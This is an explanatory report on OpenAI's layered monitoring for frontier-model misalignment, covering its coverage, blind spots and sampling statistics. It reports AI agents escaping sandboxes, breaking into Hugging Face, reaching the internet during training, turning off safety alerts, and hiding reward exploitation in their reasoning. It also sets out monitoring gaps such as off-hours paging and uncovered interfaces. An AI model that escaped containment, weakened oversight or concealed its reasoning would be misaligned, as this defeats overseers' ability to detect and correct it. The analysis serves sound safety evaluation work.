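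OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the company's expanded monitoring. The table is based on two news accounts of it, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*.

| Layer | What it receives | What it passes on | What does not reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activations | Activity the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, which go straight to layer 1 |
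| 1: reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Activity that looks suspicious | Activity that the probes neither flag nor sample |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's whole available history | Cases that may need a response or further research | Activity that the reviewer clears |
| 3: automated investigation | The case, network logs, other system data and past incidents | Alerts to people, and reports on recurring failures | Workloads that OpenAI does not class as sensitive |

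The probes are small classifiers that check the model's activations for worrying patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms, which suits their role as a gate. It does not use them on frontier reinforcement learning, which trains the most capable models by rewarding successful attempts, or on internal Codex traffic. NDTV Profit attributes this to the "sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they miss too much there or that they flag too much to be worth running.

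The layer 1 reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations, using the same context the agent had when it acted. For Codex and frontier reinforcement learning, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window. If the agent in the invented log did everything in one turn, the review would start only after record 7, after the user had received the false report. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes, which would matter most for agents that work for hours without a break.

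At layer 2, an agent reads as much of the history as is available and works out the sequence of events. It can check what an evaluation was for and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. This helps when an action looks alarming only because the reviewer has not seen the start of the log. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an escape from a sandbox, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

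Layer 3 covers internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's log with network logs and other data from outside the conversation, so it could detect a request missing from the agent's log. The alignment reviewers also compare reports across cases, so they might notice a pattern that no single log shows. For other workloads, the layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly, without these comparisons.

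Diario TI reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most workloads for models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. The share of those workloads left out is unknown, and coverage doesn't guarantee that the monitoring works. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal monitoring during routine coding work, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

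### What a 5% sample can reveal about misses

OpenAI is still testing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Because the sample is random, the company can estimate how much the probes miss:

estimated misses = harmful runs found in the sample / 0.05

Suppose the probes leave a million runs unflagged. The reviewer reads 50,000 of them, or 5%, and the later layers confirm that three were harmful. The estimated number of missed harmful runs is 3/0.05, or 60. If the probes had correctly flagged 240 other harmful runs, their true-positive rate would be about 240/300, or 80%.

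The estimate is rough because it rests on only three cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175 missed runs, which puts the true-positive rate between 58% and 95%. Even a sample with no harmful runs would be consistent with more than 70 misses. OpenAI could narrow the range by combining results over many months, as long as neither the probes nor the agents changed much.

A new kind of misconduct may be too rare to appear in the sample. If the probes miss ten runs of that kind, a 5% sample has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of including at least one. The chance reaches 95% only when the probes miss 59. The sample is therefore better for measuring a common weakness than for catching the first few cases of a new one.

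The estimate also depends on the reviewer, because a harmful run that both the probes and the reviewer miss is counted as harmless, which makes the probes look better than they are. Nearly all of the sampled runs should be harmless, so the sample also gives a useful estimate of the reviewer's false-positive rate. If the reviewer flagged 500 of the 50,000 runs and the investigators correctly cleared 497 of them, that rate would be about 1%.

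Sampling of this kind cannot measure misses in Codex traffic or frontier reinforcement learning, because neither passes through the probes. To measure the reviewer's misses there, OpenAI would have to send a random sample of the runs the reviewer cleared to an investigator or a person. OpenAI says it evaluates the system partly by auditing current internal traffic, and these audits could serve that purpose. But Diario TI notes that the post gives no numerical detection rates. OpenAI does report that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had optimised a prompt for Sol.

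### Who responds to an alert

When paging is on, a high-priority security alert usually reaches OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. The responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and try to contain the incident. Some critical alerts also pause the workload automatically.

However, Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic can page people only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. Help Net Security had reported a week earlier that only alerts at the highest severity level page the security team immediately. The false-positive rate therefore affects how quickly people respond, as well as how much work reviewers have.

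If an evaluation triggers an alert that neither pages anyone nor pauses the workload, the agent can keep acting until someone reads it. For an alert triggered at 6 p.m. on Friday and read at 9 a.m. on Monday, that would be 63 hours. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would remove most of the delay, but each false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would interrupt legitimate work.

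### Replaying the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company believes responders could have interrupted the activity "well before our models were able to access external services".

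This is the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of it.

The replay was still worth doing, because a system that failed to detect the largest known incident even in hindsight would be hard to defend. The 30-hour margin leaves time for a slow response, but it might not be enough at a weekend. The break-in began during an evaluation, and under the paging rules described in October, an alert from an evaluation would page people only during working hours.

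The replay is weak evidence about unknown incidents, mainly because OpenAI expanded the system after the break-in and already knew how it had unfolded. That knowledge probably influenced which behaviour the monitors check for and which data they receive, even if nobody adjusted a prompt to fit the recording.

It is also a single incident, and a system that catches only half of such incidents would pass a test on one of them half the time. This incident was unusually conspicuous too, because hundreds of agents exchanged messages and attacked another company's servers. A single agent that quietly copied a file might leave far fewer signs.

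Replaying a recorded break-in does not measure false alarms. A system that raised an alert about every run would also have passed the test, and would probably have raised the alert sooner. To interpret the 30 minutes, a reader would need to know how often the same settings raise an alert during harmless evaluations.

Finally, the agents in a recording cannot react to the monitors. Live agents that knew they were being monitored might write less in their reasoning or divide their work differently. OpenAI says its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning from July might do worse on a newer model.

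A stronger test would fix the monitors' settings first, then run them on incidents discovered later, mixed with many harmless runs. OpenAI's search of its 50-petabyte archive could supply some of these incidents. The test would have to include incidents found without the monitors, such as those reported by the owners of affected websites, because a monitor will do well on incidents it has already detected.

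### A breach during training in September

In September 2026, a model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The training run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Tribune reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days to strengthen security, and resumed on 1 October.

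This is better evidence than the replay because the monitors had to detect something nobody had pointed out to them, and people had to respond in real time. But it is a single success reported by OpenAI itself, which could not have reported an incident that its monitors missed. It also happened during frontier training, the only workload for which responders can be paged at any hour, so the 18 minutes are a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would respond to a similar breach by a Codex agent.

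The alert came after the model had reached the internet, so monitoring could not have kept the environment closed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore lists monitoring alongside sandboxing, safeguards that block behavior, and work on the models' alignment.

OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its researchers' work may differ from other people's. It adds that safeguards that block actions hide how a model would have acted without them. For instance, if Auto-review had refused the second request in the invented log, nobody would know whether the agent would have used the restricted file.

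### Keeping the audit out of the training reward

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how the number of misalignment flags changes between training steps to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. But it doesn't lower the reward for flagged attempts or remove them from training.

A model that gets a lower reward for flagged misconduct can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving without getting flagged. OpenAI says it has observed agents that kept exploiting their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning. An auditor that reads reasoning would then lose some of its best evidence, and the drop in flags would look like better behavior.

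Under this policy, a model that earns a reward by cheating keeps the full reward even if the monitors flag the attempt, so it may learn to cheat again. Developers therefore have to correct the task or its scoring so that cheating no longer earns the reward. Leaving the reward unchanged also means that training doesn't have to wait for each investigation to finish.

### Monitoring customers' agents

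OpenAI applies an adapted version of the system to some external use of its most capable models, covering tool use by models above the critical cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. Where the product supports it, this version can pause the conversation and ask the user to review a flagged case, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Unlike the internal system, it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

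This arrangement protects a customer's privacy and suits cases where the agent has gone against its user's wishes. It would help much less if the user wanted the harmful result, because that same user would review the pause. Other safeguards would have to handle those cases.

Coverage also depends on which interface a customer uses. According to Diario TI, the system monitors requests with tools through OpenAI's Responses API, an interface developers use to reach its models, but not through the older Chat Completions interface. The auditor may also have less context for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep.

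### What outside evaluators could test

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitoring. The claims include that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. The post comes from Apollo Research, which has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

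The last claim is difficult to support because companies often build monitors from their own models. OpenAI's replay and September case provide evidence on whether its monitors can detect an incident, but a monitor could pass both and still share a blind spot with the agents whose logs it reads. An evaluator with access to the logs could check for shared blind spots by having people, or other companies' models, read a random sample of the runs that OpenAI's reviewer had cleared.
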